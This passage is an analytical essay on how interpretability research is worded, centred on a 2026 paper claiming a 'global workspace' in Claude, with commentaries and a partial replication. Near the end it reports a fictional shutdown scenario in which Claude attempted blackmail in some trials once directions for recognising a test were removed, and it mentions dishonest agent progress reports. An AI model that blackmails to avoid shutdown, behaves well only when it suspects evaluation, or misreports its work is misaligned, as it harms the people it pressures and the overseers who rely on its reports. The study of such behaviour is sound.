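> Removing this direction made the model worse at classifying film reviews, so we claim that the direction has a causal effect on classification. To conclude that the model normally uses it to judge sentiment, we must assume that the removal disturbed nothing else the task needs. Removing a random direction had little effect, but it probably also changed the model's activity much less, so this tests the assumption only weakly. If the assumption is false, we know that the removal harms classification, but not why.

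Authors who don't want to do this can describe their results without causal words. Lin and Liu expect some people to object that such sections would become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

Lan and colleagues propose a broader system in which researchers would use a shared platform to keep reviewing papers after publication. The platform would collect failed replications, criticisms and partial results that currently disappear into chat servers and social media. Over time, the community would turn what it learned into guidelines. The proposal's first examples include running a method on random networks, reporting cases where it fails, testing explanations on new kinds of input, and backing up correlations with interventions.

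They point to medicine and biology, where researchers already use common standards for grading evidence and reporting experiments. But they also warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is, so they want guidelines to be one consideration among many. For example, a paper could pass the random-network control and still overstate what its features mean.

Lin and Liu don't report any test of whether disclosure changes what readers believe, and Lan and colleagues are still calling for their system to be built. Disclosure could lower readers' trust or raise it. A clear statement that the control was weak might lower their confidence to a more reasonable level. But a numbered section of assumptions also adds technical text, and Eriksson's meaningless equation raised many readers' opinion of the research. Some readers might take the section as proof that the authors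 had been careful, without reading the assumptions it lists.

An experiment could separate these effects by testing the same claim with no disclosure, with a disclosure that identifies a real weakness, and with boilerplate of the same length. If disclosure informs readers, identifying the weakness should lower belief in a weakly supported claim, while the boilerplate should make no difference. If the boilerplate raised belief, disclosure rules would give authors a new way to sound more certain than their evidence allows. Asking readers to explain a claim in their own words reduced the appeal of jargon in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, and this approach would not depend on authors disclosing weaknesses honestly.

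## The dispute over a "global workspace" in Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude has something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious thought in people. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), combines dozens of interventions with terms borrowed from neuroscience, so it is a good case for separating what the researchers measured from what their wording adds.

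Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to the other processors. Someone who notices a red light can then name its colour, remember it or decide to brake. In a later version by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, entry into the workspace is sudden, and brain activity either dies away or "ignites" into a sustained pattern across many regions.

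The theory is mainly about access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences, though they disagree about whether one can exist without the other.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in Claude's activity that influence which words it might produce later. They calculated how a tiny change in activity at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

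J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the activity at the last layer and position t′, where t′ is either t or a later position. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Combining it with the calculation that turns Claude's last-layer activity into a score for each token gives one direction per token at every layer.

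The method averages across texts to find general tendencies. In an invented example, a small push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and not at all in nine others, while a small push along a second direction raises it by 1 in all ten. The averages are 0.3 and 1, so the method favours the second direction.

Researchers can use this "Jacobian lens" to turn the activity at any point into a ranked list of words. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. They define the J-space as the set of patterns that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form together. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The lists make little sense in the first third of the layers and mostly show the next word in the last few, so the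 workspace claim concerns the layers in between.

### Five properties

The researchers tested the J-space for five properties that scientists commonly attribute to conscious information. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, then swap its direction for that of another sport | The new item became one of the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
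| Control on request | Tell the model to think about something, or to ignore it, while copying unrelated text | The concept appeared in many trials after "think about", in fewer after "ignore", and almost never without an instruction |
| Internal reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step of a two-step question | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as China for France, in questions about different facts | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
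| Selectivity | Swap French for Spanish in various tasks about a Spanish passage | Nearly all answers about the language changed, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish |

One of the two-step questions asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

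A successful swap does not show that the J-space is special, since swapping other activity related to spiders might work just as well. The researchers therefore used a different method to find the activity associated with each concept, and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. In the reporting task, the inside part made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part succeeded in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

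The researchers did the same for two-step questions. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they blocked re-entry. This result is more impressive than the first. They had chosen the directions for their effect on words, so an effect on the model's reports was to be expected, but the method did not guarantee that the same directions would affect intermediate steps.

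The evidence for flexible use is weaker, because most ordinary swaps failed. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may miss the directions Claude uses for them.

### One finding in two vocabularies

The central finding, without neuroscience terms, is roughly this:

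For each token in Claude's vocabulary, researchers found a direction in the model's activity that tends to make that token more likely later in the text. Swapping two of these directions often changed Claude's answers when it had to name something or solve a two-step problem, but it did not change the language in which Claude continued a passage.

With terms like those in the paper, it becomes:

> Claude has a **global workspace** that **broadcasts** its **consciously accessible thoughts**. Swapping two of these **thoughts** often changed the model's answers when it named something or solved a two-step problem. A swap did not change the language in which the model continued a passage, a task it does **automatically**.

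| Marked words | What they add |
|---|---|
| global workspace | That the directions form one system with limited capacity, which connects specialised processors |
| broadcasts | That this system makes the same information available to all of those processors |
| consciously accessible | That the directions do for Claude what conscious access does for people. Some readers will also infer that Claude has experiences. |
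| thoughts | That the model is thinking about whatever word a direction promotes |
| automatically | That continuing a passage is like the things people do without paying attention |

Some of these additions have their own evidence. For "broadcasts", the researchers found that in the middle layers, the network's next processing step amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in those layers that were best at copying J-space directions from one position in the text to another. In one test, they added a concept's direction to Claude's activity and asked Claude what thought, if any, it detected. Switching off those heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. A writer could include all of this in the plain version without using the word "broadcast".

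### How close is the match?

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of them, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that "global workspace" can run together:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
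- Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has.
- That stream has the structure described by global workspace theory.

They think the paper strongly supports the first claim and provides suggestive evidence for the second. Representations used in arithmetic and in creative writing, for example, could both be available for report without influencing each other much. The J-space directions might also be unusually influential because the lens selects directions with large effects, whether or not they have anything else in common.

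The third claim requires four further things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| What the theory requires | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules working in parallel | None so far |
| A workspace with limited capacity | About 25 directions were active at once. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. |
| Broadcast to all the modules | The directions have a wide influence, but it isn't clear what "all the modules" would mean in a network without clear modules |
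| Entry that depends on what is already in the workspace | When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals. Nobody knows what mechanism controls entry. |

Even the capacity is hard to measure. Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens may miss concepts without a single-token name, which would make the capacity seem too small. Dehaene and Naccache, in their commentary, suspect that the estimate of 25 is too high because several of the words may describe one idea.

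Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but they list differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that keep circulating, whereas information passes through Claude's layers only once for each token, although the model can then read the text it has written. They also predicted that the brain has neurons dedicated to the workspace, but the J-space has no units of its own. They are experts, but they also have a stake in the theory, since they helped develop it and the paper treats it as a useful guide to AI.

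They initially thought the paper hadn't demonstrated ignition, and proposed giving the model inputs of graded strength. A later analysis did something similar by blending the input for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly as the blend shifted from one country to the other. From about the start of the supposed workspace, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country and then switched abruptly to the pattern for the other.

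The theory predicts this abrupt switch, but it appeared in the activity as a whole and not only in the J-space, where it developed somewhat sooner. The paper also cites earlier research that found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other models. Abrupt switching may therefore be common in language models, which would make it weak evidence for a workspace. Aran Nayebi, who works on both AI and neuroscience, has objected that the match between Claude and the theory is too broad, and ignition is a good example of this problem.

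### What the theory contributed

Gurnee and colleagues can reasonably defend their vocabulary on the grounds that they used the theory to decide what to test. They searched only for directions connected with verbal report, then found that these directions also had the other properties the theory predicts. If technical terms are judged by whether they lead to new predictions, "workspace" was of some use.

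The best example came from a psychological test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, a passage about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and Claude then had to name either France or a different country. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the direction from the later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. If the direction only promoted the word "France", removing it early should not have made Claude say the word more often when told to avoid it.

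The theory also led the researchers to a training method. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a task should change how it performs that task. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without any interruption, on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. The average dishonesty score of its progress reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

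Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks that various theories of language models could have motivated this training, so its success is not much evidence for this one. In his commentary, he gives an engineering reason to expect something like the J-space. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere. If many circuits need the same result, it is efficient to represent it with a consistent direction, much as a program is easier to build when its parts exchange data in a standard format. He calls this store a "cognitive space" or "working memory", so his alternative also borrows from psychology.

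The machine-learning researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv makes the stronger objection that the experiments don't depend on the neuroscience. This is true of the results, because the swap from "spider" to "ant" would change the answer from 8 to 6 whatever anyone called it. It is less clearly true of the research as a whole. Nanda was surprised that telling the model to think about something affected the J-space, and has no good explanation of how it does, so researchers who began with his engineering argument might not have tried it. But a theory that helps researchers design experiments doesn't have to appear in their description of the results.

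The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has questioned whether the idea of a workspace in Claude can be falsified, and some passages in the paper make this a fair concern. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a language model's automatic tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, no automatic task could need it. They also acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. If a swap fails, they can say that the lens missed part of the true workspace.

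More specific claims could have been shown to be false. For example, the claim that the J-space is privileged would have failed if activity outside it had controlled the model's reports just as effectively as activity inside it. The idea of a workspace would be easier to test if researchers had to predict which tasks need it before running the experiment.

### A partial replication

Nanda and two researchers he mentors repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. They calculated the lens from 25 short texts instead of 1,000. He reports that they replicated the core claims, but the individual results were mixed.

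| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing verbal reports with swaps | Weak but positive effect |
| Thinking about something on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate words in another language | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps of the middle step had some effect, but swaps of the final answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

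Related words may have similar directions, so in a two-step question, swapping "France" for another country could change the answer "Paris" even if the model never worked out the country first. In Claude, the middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, which is evidence of two separate steps. The Qwen results don't rule out the possibility that overlapping directions alone changed the answer.

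Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that the failures could be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. That may be right, but the replication was least successful on the tests of multi-step reasoning, which are the best reason to call the J-space a workspace rather than a list of words the model might say.

### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs several functions associated with conscious access, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They note that some theories tie consciousness to biology, which these experiments can't address.

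The commentators draw different conclusions from the same term. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". On that view, a workspace in Claude would be evidence of some degree of consciousness, although they think Claude's lack of a body and lasting memory makes its sense of self very different from ours. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models, but remain highly uncertain about experience. A reader's theory of consciousness therefore partly determines what she takes "Claude has a global workspace" to imply.

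When researchers removed the most active J-space directions, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general, which doesn't require it to have any. Taken alone, the change in Claude's descriptions of itself is particularly easy to misread as evidence that they had been reports of something real.

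### The paper and the company's summary

Most people who heard about the research probably didn't read the paper, which is very long. Anthropic also published a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes the same experiments in more everyday and often more mental terms.

| | Paper | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the lens | A concept the model is "poised to verbalize" | The word is "on its mind" |
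| Removing the J-space | Removed the ten strongest directions at each position, in some of the layers | "deleting the J-space entirely", followed by a more accurate description |
| Making the same swap in different questions | Succeeded in 76 of 192 trials | Describes successful swaps of France for China, with no overall rate |
| "Damn" in the lens after an instruction not to think about something | Possibly a reaction to failing, but may only reflect the instruction | "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" |

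Anthropic's summary of a blackmail test omits an important number, the rate at which Claude attempted blackmail. In the fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as Claude read the emails, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. After the researchers removed the directions for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, or 7%. In the summary, Anthropic calls the change concerning and says that Claude now threatened blackmail "some of the time", but doesn't mention that Claude still refused in the large majority of trials.

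Both accounts treat the result as evidence that Claude behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda suggests that at least some of the effect may have occurred simply because removing those directions stopped the model from writing words like "fictional" in its reasoning. What it writes there affects what it does next. The share of trials in which it stated that the scenario was a test did fall from 71% to 3%.

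The summary isn't bolder than the paper in every respect. The paper has "global workspace" in its title and refers to the model's thoughts, while the summary plainly says that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. Besides its different wording, the summary has fewer numbers and fewer alternative explanations.

The episode can't show that style affected trust, because nobody gave comparable readers the same evidence in plain wording. Expert reactions can't show this either. Nanda found the evidence for a cognitive space overwhelming but had no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace, which suggests that the neuroscience did little to persuade him. But he also writes that he already suspected such a space existed and needed little evidence, so a plainly worded paper would probably have convinced him too.
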